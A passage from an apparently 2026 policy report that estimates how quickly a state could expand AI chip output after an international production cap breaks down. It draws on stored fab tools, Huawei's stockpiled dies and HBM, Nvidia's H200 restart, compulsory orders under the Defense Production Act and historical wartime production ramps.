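Tools already running on other chips are the quickest to use. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites TSMC's statement that its 5- and 3-nanometre generations share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. Within the 5-nanometre family, which includes the process for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, engineers can switch a line between versions by changing settings such as temperature and pressure. Moving to another generation takes more work, but TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026).

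Packaging lines can also switch, though less completely. The older and newer forms of CoWoS share some machines for cutting and attaching dies but need different processes to make the interposer, the layer that connects the dies. Analysts predicted that the newer form would rise from 35 to 45 per cent of CoWoS capacity between the first and second quarters of 2025.

Idle lines take longer because engineers have to requalify them. VerWey reports that a power failure in Texas in February 2021 stopped fabs owned by Samsung, NXP and Infineon for several weeks, which gives a rough lower bound on restart time. Those fabs still had their crews and suppliers, so a line that had been idle for years would presumably need months.

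Stored tools save time only if there is a cleanroom ready for them. A new packaging plant takes about 18 months to build, so a state could order tools ten months into construction and receive them as the cleanroom opened. Having those tools in storage from the start wouldn't bring production forward. The exceptions are tools with a lead time longer than the construction period and tools that the state can't buy. For a state cut off from ASML, a stored EUV machine could determine whether it can have an advanced fab.

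The saving can be expressed in months. Suppose a state has running capacity *R* and stored or idle capacity *S*, and needs *t* months to bring the second into production. If *g* is the yearly growth factor in the commercial baseline, then:

months saved = 12 × ln(1 + *S*/*R*) ÷ ln *g* − *t*

The first term is the time the state would need to add the same capacity at the commercial rate. A state that packages 10,000 wafers a month and has idle lines for another 40,000 would take about 24 months to reach 50,000 at the baseline growth rate of 2.2 times a year. If it can restart the idle lines in six months, it saves 18 months. If it has idle lines for only 10,000 more, it saves between four and five months. A state with 100,000 running and 10,000 idle saves nothing, because growth at the commercial rate would add that much in six weeks, which is less time than the restart takes.

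This calculation ignores any new tools that arrive in the meantime, and it applies only if packaging is the slowest step. The gain comes only once, so it changes the forecast's starting point but not its later growth rate.

### What decays in storage

A stored machine is rarely ready to use. Lithography tools have to place patterns with nanometre accuracy, so engineers must recalibrate them after a move. Rubber seals harden with age, lubricants degrade, and moisture or dust can damage mirrors and lenses. Hamling notes that components are sometimes delayed, damaged or lost on the way to a new fab, and that moving used equipment from an existing fab causes similar problems.

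Keeping a tool installed, powered and supplied with clean gas should slow this decay, but it costs money every month and requires a crew. The crew's skills are a separate problem from the machine's condition.

The manufacturer's support may be harder to preserve than the hardware. A state may need the maker to renew software licences, supply spare parts and send service engineers. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) judged that if Washington required a licence for every sale or service involving equipment with any American content, it could stop Chinese expansion immediately and leave existing fabs severely impaired, if not inoperable, within six months. That is a forecast by analysts who favour tighter controls, and it concerns fabs in daily use, which wear out parts faster than machines in storage do. But it suggests that stored tools might run only briefly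 without a stock of spare parts.

A state could strip some machines for parts to repair others. If it had to sacrifice one in four, a reserve that looked sufficient for 40,000 wafers a month would support 30,000. The loss could be larger if failures were concentrated in one type of tool, because every wafer has to pass through each type. If only half the machines for one step worked, the line would run at half its planned capacity even if all the other machines worked.

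### China's tool purchases

China's purchases under American export controls are the closest real example of a country buying chipmaking tools before other countries could block the sales. The United States introduced its first broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Patel and colleagues found that toolmakers' sales to China then rose sharply, as Chinese companies exploited gaps in the rules that they expected governments to close.

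Much of the money came through a network of fabs linked to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, 27 per cent more than in 2023, after buying almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Together with SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of advanced processors, and the memory maker CXMT, it would rank second, behind TSMC. More than half of the network's equipment came from American companies.

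China is still buying chipmaking tools. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, or around €9 billion, although Tom's Hardware notes that this share is lower than in 2023 to 2025. Export controls bar sales of EUV machines to China, so China's reserve lacks the tool that would be hardest to replace.

The tools' output is less impressive than the sums spent on them. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC had made tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's Ascend AI chips by October 2024, using processes roughly equivalent to 7 and 6 nanometres. The four American designers used about 180,000 wafers made with more advanced processes in 2024 alone. SMIC's process reached the market in 2023, five years after TSMC's equivalent, and was rumoured in the industry to have poor yields on large chips.

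Dividing those wafers by the $7.3 billion would be wrong, because the wafers came from SMIC's lines, while much of Huawei's money went into fabs still under construction. A country can become one of the world's largest tool buyers within two years, but turning the tools into chips takes longer. Tools bought shortly before a cap collapsed would add little to output in the first year unless the buildings and crews were ready.

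### Nvidia's H200 restart

Nvidia's attempt to revive the H200, an AI chip from its older Hopper generation, tested how fast a company can bring back a product it has been winding down. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 available, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC*. Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order as China demand jumps* (2025) reported on 31 December that Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more. The extra production was due to start in the second quarter of 2026.

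Suppliers restarted production sooner than that. IFP estimates that Nvidia's suppliers made about 250,000 new H200s between early January and early March, or 125,000 a month. That is nearly half the peak sales rate for the H100 and H200, which was about 264,000 a month in the third quarter of 2024 (791,000 for the quarter). If production began in December, as IFP thinks likely, the rate was closer to 83,000 a month, or about a third of the peak.

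Even the lower rate seems too fast for chips that started as blank wafers, which would need months in the fab and then weeks of packaging and assembly. Many of the 250,000 chips were therefore probably in production before the restart, or used dies that Nvidia already had. If so, the episode mainly shows how quickly suppliers can package and assemble partly finished chips. Industry sources told IFP that the American company Amkor did most of this work, which would have reduced the load on TSMC's own packaging lines.

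Political decisions interrupted the restart almost immediately. Makers of circuit boards and other H200 parts had been working around the clock for deliveries in March but paused production in January after Chinese customs blocked shipments, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). In early March, Nvidia reportedly halted production of the chip and moved the TSMC capacity to its new Rubin generation. On 17 March, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had orders from China and was restarting production, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026).

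Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips. Another 600,000 or so never reached customers and were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Some of these may have come from Nvidia's old stock, so we can't tell from the total how many chips the restarted line made.

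The H200 was about as easy to revive as an AI chip could be. Nvidia did not need to reopen a building, take tools out of storage or bring back retired engineers. It was still selling small numbers of Hopper chips, 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The fab lines that make them are similar to those for Blackwell, the memory stacks are the same as in Nvidia's B200, and the packaging is the same type that Google uses for its TPUs.

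The restart also didn't increase the industry's total capacity. Each H200 uses six memory stacks and each B200 uses eight, so IFP calculates that 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s if memory is scarce. The case is evidence that a state could switch products quickly if a production cap had left its fabs busy with phone chips. If the state's production lines had been idle for ten years, the case gives only a lower bound on the restart time.

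### Could inspectors remove the advantage?

An agreement could require inspectors to count chipmaking tools and seal any that were idle. EUV machines would be the easiest to track because only one company makes them and they are enormous. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to VerWey. If inspectors found every stored tool and the agreement required destroying them, the state would have no reserve and the forecaster should set *S* to zero.

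Sealing tools is weaker than destroying them. Inspectors can tell from a seal that somebody has opened a crate or restarted a line, but the seal can't stop a government that has openly left the agreement. Sealed tools therefore still shorten breakout time, though the state loses the chance to qualify them in secret. If qualification takes six months, its rivals get up to six months' warning that they would otherwise have missed. An agreement could lengthen the delay by storing essential parts in another country, much as Plan A would place data centres abroad.

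China's experience with export controls shows how inspectors might miss tools. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was on an American blacklist, but the other could import equipment for older kinds of chip. They add that a company could have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, so they recommend repeated checks after installation. A treaty could be much stricter than these export rules, which put no permanent inspectors on site. Packaging tools and spare parts would still be easier to hide than an EUV machine.

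A production cap that allows phone and computer chips leaves the state with a reserve of chipmaking tools that it has no need to hide. Inspectors can count those tools and check what they make, but they can't seal them without stopping production that the agreement permits.

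## Adjusting for stockpiled memory, dies and finished chips

A state may also have stored the parts that go into AI chips, or the chips themselves. Unlike a stored machine, which can make chips for years, a stored die can be used in only one chip. A ramp rate describes growth in a flow, which is an amount per unit of time (50,000 new dies a month). Stored parts are a stock, which is an amount held at one moment (a million dies in a warehouse), and they add a burst of output that ends when the scarcest part runs out.

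If a state holds *D* dies and *M* memory stacks, and each chip needs *d* dies and *m* stacks, then:

chips from stock = packaging yield × the smaller of (*D* ÷ *d*) and (*M* ÷ *m*)

Suppose a state has 1.2 million dies and 4 million memory stacks, and each chip takes two dies and eight stacks. The dies are enough for 600,000 chips, but the memory is enough for only 500,000. With a packaging yield of 80 per cent, the state gets 400,000 working chips. Another million dies would not increase that number, because memory is the limit. If the packaging lines can turn out 40,000 working chips a month, the burst of production lasts ten months. Doubling the packaging capacity would shorten it to five months, but the total would still be 400,000 chips.

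The state can build new lines while the stock lasts. A new processor fab takes 25 to 31 months to build even in Taiwan, so a ten-month burst would leave a gap in output of more than a year. The state could keep some output going until the fab opened by spreading the 400,000 chips over 28 months, at about 14,000 a month, but it would give up most of the early surge. Either way, the fab's output would grow no faster afterwards, unless the stock had funded extra construction or kept the packaging crews in practice.

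### Huawei's foreign parts

Huawei built the best-documented stockpile of AI chip parts. It obtained processor dies from TSMC through shell companies, in breach of American export controls, and bought HBM from Samsung before new controls took effect. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government officials who put the number of dies at more than two million. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip contains two of these dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of the chips survived packaging. Two million dies would yield about 750,000 working chips.

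That estimate relies entirely on anonymous sources, and the true number of dies may be higher. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates more than 2.9 million dies, which would raise the total to about 1.09 million chips at the same yield.

Huawei also needed enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The American plan to restrict HBM sales leaked in August 2024, but the government didn't announce the controls until 2 December and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in that last month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses.

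Other Chinese companies also wanted memory, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. With the higher die count, this makes memory the scarcer part.

| Dies held | Memory stacks held | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Working chips at 75 per cent yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 13 million | 1 million | 1.63 million | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million | 13 million | 1.45 million | 1.63 million | 1.09 million |
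| 2.9 million | 10.4 million | 1.45 million | 1.3 million | 975,000 |

The table counts only foreign parts and assumes that every die went into a 910C. Huawei also had new dies from SMIC, so running out of TSMC dies would not have stopped production. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the simpler 910B. That was far more than Huawei had memory for, so memory limited production.

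Huawei doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Patel and colleagues estimated that it would ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, or about 54,000 a month. At that rate, 750,000 chips would last 14 months and 975,000 would last 18. Packaging capacity may have been higher if the lines spent some of the year waiting for memory.

### When the memory ran out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026, the most that Chinese-made HBM could support without smuggling.

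Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

One reason is that Huawei's stock of memory probably lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of its 10.4 million stacks, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million could supply 280,000 more 910Cs at a yield of 80 per cent. Epoch AI thinks Huawei would have used another 150,000 chips' worth of its stock in 2025 without smuggled memory, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. In its model, Huawei finishes the stock in 2026.

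Huawei also designed a chip that could do without HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower, cheaper kind of memory that Chinese factories already make in large quantities. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei got round some of the problem by aiming the chip at the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the company is aiming to make about 750,000 of them in 2026. (The match with the CSIS calculation is a coincidence.)

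Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2026 is 1.5 million chips.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | New Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with new Chinese HBM are close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues predicted. Their forecast went wrong mainly because Huawei had more foreign memory left than they thought and found a substitute for the rest. However, the split between foreign and Chinese memory is uncertain. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei did not say where its HBM came from. Huawei may therefore depend more on stockpiled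 or smuggled memory than Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

### Mistaking a burst for growth

A forecaster who sees only total output can easily mistake a burst of chips made from stockpiled parts for a high ramp rate. In the invented example below, a state's output from new parts grows by 50% each year. The state also has enough stockpiled parts for 600,000 chips, but it can use few of them in the first year because its packaging lines are still starting up.

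| Year | Chips from new parts | Chips from stock | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | – |
| 2 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 450,000 | 0 | 450,000 | Down 44 per cent |

Extending the growth rate from the second year would give a forecast of 2.1 million chips in the third, nearly five times the real figure. The mistake would become clear when output dropped in the third year, but by then a rival government may have based its plans on the forecast. To avoid this, the forecaster should subtract the chips made from stock before calculating any growth rate, then add them back as a single quantity. Those chips count in full towards a target for total chips, but they help meet a monthly target only until the stock runs out.

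Huawei's output could be misleading in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so 1.5 million in 2026 would be almost 1.9 times as many. At that growth rate, Huawei would make 2.8 million in 2027. But 430,000 of the chips in 2026 depend on stockpiled HBM. If the stockpile runs out and Huawei's supply of memory from other sources stays level, output will fall by 29 per cent to 1.07 million. Supply from those sources would have to grow by 40 per cent to keep output at 1.5 million.

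Part of the fall is already visible. Only 750,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 have HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025. Total computing power is also growing more slowly than the number of chips. Epoch AI rates its estimated 2026 output as equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Applying the same ratings to Patel and colleagues' estimate of the 2025 chip mix gives about 575,000, so computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.5. The new 950PR does fewer calculations per second than the older 910C.

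### How stored chips age

If new chips get faster by a factor of *g* each year, a chip stored for *t* years is 1 ÷ *g*^*t* as fast as a new one.

| Yearly improvement in new designs | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 1.35 times | 74% | 41% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 times | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The middle rate is AI 2027's projection for chip efficiency. The fastest roughly matches Huawei's plan to double performance with each generation from the Ascend 950 in 2026 to the 970 in late 2028.

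Dies become outdated more slowly than this plan implies. Epoch AI expects SMIC's manufacturing process to fit only 20 per cent more transistors into the same area by the time of the 970, an improvement of about 1.1 times a year. Most of the planned gain would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A stored die would still have most of the computing power of a new die of the same size.

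A cap that also slowed chip design would help stockpiled chips keep their value. In a production shutdown, designers would have no production lines to test their ideas on, so chip performance might improve by a factor of only 1.1 a year or less. At a factor of 1.1, a five-year-old chip would have 62 per cent of the performance of a new one. If the cap instead limited chip use but not design, and performance doubled every year, it would have 3 per cent. Chips stockpiled during a shutdown would fall behind new ones faster once the cap failed and design work resumed.

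Ageing matters most to a state competing with rivals that have newer chips. It matters less if the aim is to complete a training run of a fixed size, because an old chip still does as many calculations a second as it did when new. The main drawback is that older chips use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell, so a state that is short of power might not be able to run its whole stock of older chips.

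Scarcity can more than offset the value a chip loses as it ages, because a buyer who can't get the world's best chip compares an old one with whatever else is available. According to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September, even though Huawei had a newer generation on sale.

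Stored memory can also become obsolete because new chips don't accept it. Huawei's stockpile consisted largely of 16-gigabyte stacks of an older type, but even the smaller version of the 950DT needs faster 24-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI therefore assumes Huawei will use up the old stacks in 910Cs. A state that stores memory also has to store matching dies or keep making an old design.

### Dies, memory or finished chips

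Parts are much cheaper to stockpile than finished chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. If that paid for all of the two to three million dies, each cost between $170 and $250. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, the 128 gigabytes in a 910C would cost $1,920. The memory and two dies for one chip would come to about $2,300 or $2,400, before packaging losses. The finished board sold for roughly $13,000 at the start of 2026. That price includes the seller's profit and the effects of scarcity, so a state that owned the factory would pay less. It could still stockpile parts for several chips for the price of one board.

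| | Dies | Memory stacks | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 910C | $340–500 | About $1,900 | About $13,000 (selling price) |
| What the state still needs | Memory, packaging and testing | Dies, packaging and testing | Servers, data centres and power |
| How the stock loses value | Slowly, if matching memory is available | Suddenly, if new chips need another type | As fast as new chips improve |
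| Ease of hiding | Easiest | Easy, though purchases may leave traces | Hardest |

Stockpiling finished chips is worth the extra cost for a state that expects to need them within weeks or has no packaging lines. A state with more time and idle packaging lines is better off stockpiling memory and dies.

The physical shelf life of stockpiled memory, dies and finished chips is uncertain. Sealed, dry storage should slow corrosion of the metal contacts on dies and memory. Finished boards have more components that could fail. If Epoch AI's accounting is right, Huawei is still using memory in 2026 that it bought in 2024, but that is only two years of storage. A state planning for a cap of ten or twenty years would have to test samples regularly and replace parts that had deteriorated.

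Inspectors would struggle to find a hidden store of dies. Each Huawei die has an area of about 666 square millimetres, according to CSIS. At the usual wafer thickness, the silicon in two million of them would fill about one cubic metre. Protective trays would take up far more space, but the whole stock could still fit in an ordinary warehouse.

Purchases are easier to detect. Analysts suspected two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, of smuggling after the companies reported sharp rises in monthly revenue. Patel and colleagues say these companies supplied China with HBM attached to chips that didn't work, so inspectors who counted only loose memory stacks would have missed it. A more reliable method would be for inspectors at the fabs and memory plants to compare the number of parts leaving with the number of finished chips.

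That record would have to begin before governments announced the cap. More than half of China's 13 million HBM stacks arrived in the month between the announcement of the American controls and the compliance deadline. Governments would probably take much longer than a month to negotiate and ratify an international cap, and a state that doubted the cap would last could use that time to stockpile.

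## Adjusting for state money and compulsory orders

Once its stored parts run out, a state depends on new production. It can pay for factories that no company would risk building and order firms to serve it before other customers. Whether this would have made the expansion after 2023 much faster depends on what held the companies back. A state can remove delays caused by caution or by competition between customers, but it can do much less to shorten the time needed to build a cleanroom or adjust a machine.

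### Why chipmakers held back

TSMC had plenty of money but worried about whether demand would last. It held $106 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, almost twice the most it then planned to invest that year, according to *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (TSMC, 2026). On the January call, an analyst asked about fears of an AI bubble, and the chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that he was very nervous too (TSMC, 2026). He had spent three or four months questioning AI customers and cloud companies about their plans and checking their finances. 张 reports that by October TSMC was also sending its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centres.

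CNAS traces this caution to earlier losses. During the shortages after the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to secure supply, and chipmakers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle capacity. Memory makers have been through several such cycles, which cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC also reserves some capacity for customers with long records of steady orders, such as Apple, even when that means accepting lower prices.

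A government could remove the doubt about demand by promising to buy the output, and it could also shorten price negotiations. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) found that ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts. Memory makers had lost their reason to switch more lines to HBM, and customers would not settle the next round of prices until 2027. A government could pay the makers the difference immediately or order them to switch.

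| Delay | What a government could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about future demand | Guarantee purchases | Little |
| Bargaining over price | Pay more, or set terms by law | Little |
| Permits | Grant exemptions | Site preparation |
| Rival customers | Put its own orders first | The time a new wafer spends in the fab |
| Building cleanrooms | Pay for extra shifts and start several at once | Most of the construction time |
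| Making tools | Fund toolmakers' expansion | Years before new tool factories deliver |
| Installation, qualification and training | Pay for more staff | Most of it |

TSMC's second Arizona fab gives a rough measure of the last row. The building was complete by January 2026, and customers badly wanted its chips, but production is due to start only in the third quarter of 2027. That is a gap of at least 18 months, including any wait for tools. TSMC has tried to speed up the work, but the start is only slightly earlier than it projected in January, when it promised production in the second half of 2027.

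### TSMC's late increase in spending

According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. The peak was about $36 billion in 2022. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026) gives $29.8 billion for 2024 and $40.9 billion for 2025. Subtracting these from the company's three-year total of $101 billion leaves about $30 billion for 2023. TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026 and raised this to $60–64 billion in July (TSMC, 2026). It left the figure unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

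Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* blames the chip shortage of 2026 on this lack of earlier investment. A rough calculation supports the argument but suggests that the lost capacity was modest. If TSMC had kept spending at its 2022 rate in 2023 and 2024, it would have invested about $12.5 billion more. A common industry estimate is that a 3-nanometre fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs $20 billion. At that price, spending three-quarters of the extra money on advanced fabs, the same share as in the 2026 budget, would have added about 23,000 wafers a month, or 280,000 a year.

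Chiam and colleagues expect smartphones to take 437,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2026, and all customers outside AI to take about 40 per cent of output. Those figures imply that AI chips get at least 650,000 wafers. Another 280,000 wafers would have raised AI's supply by at most 43 per cent, equal to between five and six months of growth at the commercial baseline of 2.2 times a year. If TSMC had spent at its 2025 rate from the start of 2023, the gain would have equalled eight or nine months of growth.

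Both figures are probably too high. A fab that TSMC paid for in 2024 might not have reached full output by 2026, and the toolmakers might not have been able to fill the orders. Before late 2025, extra 3-nanometre capacity would have done little for AI because the existing lines had spare capacity and packaging was the tighter constraint. A government would also have needed to know in 2023 that the demand was real, which TSMC was still checking in 2026.

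TSMC planned for slower growth than in the packaging boom. In January 2026 it expected revenue from AI processors to grow by 55 to 60 per cent a year from 2024 to 2029. Price rises add to revenue, so the planned growth in output was presumably lower still. Wei would not give a new number in July but said growth would be stronger. A government that guaranteed purchases could have persuaded TSMC to plan for more output, though not to deliver it at once.

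### Growth after the caution lifted

From 2026 onwards, the commercial expansion looks much more like one that a government might direct, because customers are willing to pay almost anything and TSMC is building as fast as it can. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) cites Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, as saying that the company used to have four or five fabs under construction at a time and now has nearly 20, which is still not enough.

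The money has had little immediate effect on output. Wei said in January that the year's investment would add almost nothing to production in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Chiam and colleagues judged in March that TSMC would be short of cleanroom space for two years, however much it spent. Meanwhile, the company has been getting more wafers from existing lines. According to CNAS, it has delayed maintenance to do so, which could reduce output later.

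Capacity grows faster where preparation began earlier. TSMC started volume production of its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025, in fabs it had been planning for years, and 张 reports that TSMC expects annual capacity to more than double in 2027. A government that paid for such fabs on the first day of its expansion would get a similar increase, but only after waiting more than two years for them to start production.

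If the state orders fabs immediately instead of hesitating for two years, the forecast therefore changes much more in its third and fourth years than in its first two. A forecaster who raises the growth factor from the first month because the state is rich and determined will predict the extra output too early.

The supply of chipmaking tools limits how many fabs anyone can equip. The industry association SEMI forecasts that sales of wafer-fab equipment will rise by 23.1 per cent in 2026, 21.8 per cent in 2027 and 14.1 per cent in 2028, reaching about $200 billion. At that pace, sales would take nearly four years to double. TSMC's expected needs grew by 90 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, so it can meet them only by taking tools that other chipmakers would have bought. For example, if TSMC normally bought a quarter of the world's tools, it would need 39 per cent of the larger 2026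 supply.

A single state can outbid or overrule other buyers in this way. A coalition that included every major chipmaking country would have few outsiders to take tools from, so its growth would depend more on how fast toolmakers expanded. Toolmakers could exceed SEMI's forecast if a government guaranteed their orders too, since they fear overbuilding just as chipmakers do. But they would have to expand their factories and find more parts.

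In July, TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion plan because the company had arranged tools well ahead. In October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, though he again stressed the advance planning. Wei has called public money nice to have but less important than technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust. He had an interest in saying so, because he was answering a question about competition from Intel, which has American government backing. It is harder to dismiss his estimate that a new chip technology takes five to seven years to develop, build for and bring to volume. A state that restarts an existing process avoids the development part of that time.

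### Compulsory orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the American president the best-known powers of this kind. Under its first title, the government can attach a priority rating to an order. A company must normally accept a rated order for something it already supplies, and must deliver it before unrated orders if it can't deliver both on time. The company passes the rating on to its suppliers, who pass it on to theirs. There are two levels, DO and DX, and DX orders come first. A company that deliberately disobeys can be fined or prosecuted, and one that delays another customer's goods to comply is legally protected against that customer's claims.

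The Pentagon routinely places about 300,000 of these orders a year, mostly at the lower level. The president can also allocate scarce materials across the civilian market, but must first find that the materials are essential to national defence and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Taking phone companies' share of advanced wafers would probably require this broader power. Under other parts of the act, the government can make loans, commit to purchases and let competitors coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

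A priority order changes who gets the output, and it applies only where American law does. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are in Taiwan, and those planned for Arizona will not start until 2027. The first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, which could include Nvidia's Blackwell processors, but in January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant there. If the cap had collapsed that month, Taiwan's government could have requisitioned far more than the US government, which could have claimed the Arizona wafers but would have needed help abroad to turn most of them into finished chips.

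Chiam and colleagues estimate that if TSMC switched a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers on its 3-nanometre lines to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. They were considering a fall in phone sales, but the same calculation applies to a government order.

The estimate may be conservative. A quarter of 437,000 is about 109,000 wafers, so the estimate implies only six or seven Rubins per wafer. About 60 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer, and each Rubin uses two, so a wafer could hold about 30 Rubins before losses to defects. A Rubin system also needs central processors and networking chips from the same 3-nanometre lines, which might explain much of the gap. If the estimate leaves out those other chips, the true number of processors could be several times higher.

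How much a transfer helps depends on how much of the line AI chips already use. If AI has a share *a* of the wafers and the government takes a fraction *x* of everyone else's, then:

growth in AI wafers = 1 + *x* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*

Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of 3-nanometre output at just under 60 per cent in 2026 and forecast 86 per cent in 2027. The table compares these with a share of 10 per cent, roughly the share of all advanced wafers that the four big American designers used in 2025. The figures in brackets show how many months of growth at the baseline rate would give the same increase.

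| AI's share before the transfer | A quarter of other wafers transferred | All other wafers transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.25 times (18 months) | 10 times (35 months) |
| 60% | 1.17 times (2 months) | 1.67 times (8 months) |
| 86% | 1.04 times (under 1 month) | 1.16 times (2 months) |

By 2027, a government that seized every remaining wafer on these lines would gain only about as much as one that took a quarter of them in 2026. Phone makers are moving to newer processes or losing their places to AI companies that pay more, so most of the shift to AI will already have happened through the market. Chiam and colleagues say that AI companies plainly get priority, and the falling share of phones supports this, though TSMC insists that it does not favour any customer.

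Compulsory orders would increase AI chip output most if a production cap had held AI chips to a small share of the output of busy lines. But engineers can't turn a half-made phone chip into an AI processor, so an order could redirect only new wafers. If those take three or four months in the fab and another ten weeks to reach a customer, the first extra chips would arrive about six months after the order.

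They would also need memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's demand for HBM, measured in gigabits. But a gigabit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary memory, so the same wafers would yield between 20 and 27 per cent of HBM demand. That is still plenty, as 700,000 Rubins with 288 gigabytes each would need only about 5 per cent of that demand. However, memory makers would have to convert lines and find room to stack the dies, and two of the three makers are South Korean.

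Packaging could be a more immediate problem. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, partly because TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to match the limited supply of processor wafers. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. An order that covers only processors would therefore produce many fewer chips than the formula suggests.

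### Wars, vaccines and shells

Four American or international programmes give some idea of how quickly governments can expand production. The figures are rounded.

| Programme | Output at the start | Later output | Average growth per year | Time to large output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 6,000 in 1940 | 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943, 96,000 in 1944 | 2.0 times | Two to three years |
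| US synthetic rubber | 8,000 tons in 1941 | 22,000 in 1942, 230,000 in 1943, 760,000 in 1944 | 4.6 times | About two years |
| Covid-19 vaccines | None in early 2020 | About 9 billion doses given by the end of 2021 | Undefined, as output began at zero | About 15 months to the first billion doses |
| US 155 mm shells | 14,000 a month in early 2022 | 28,000 a month in late 2023, about 40,000 in mid-2025 | 1.4 times | Target postponed |

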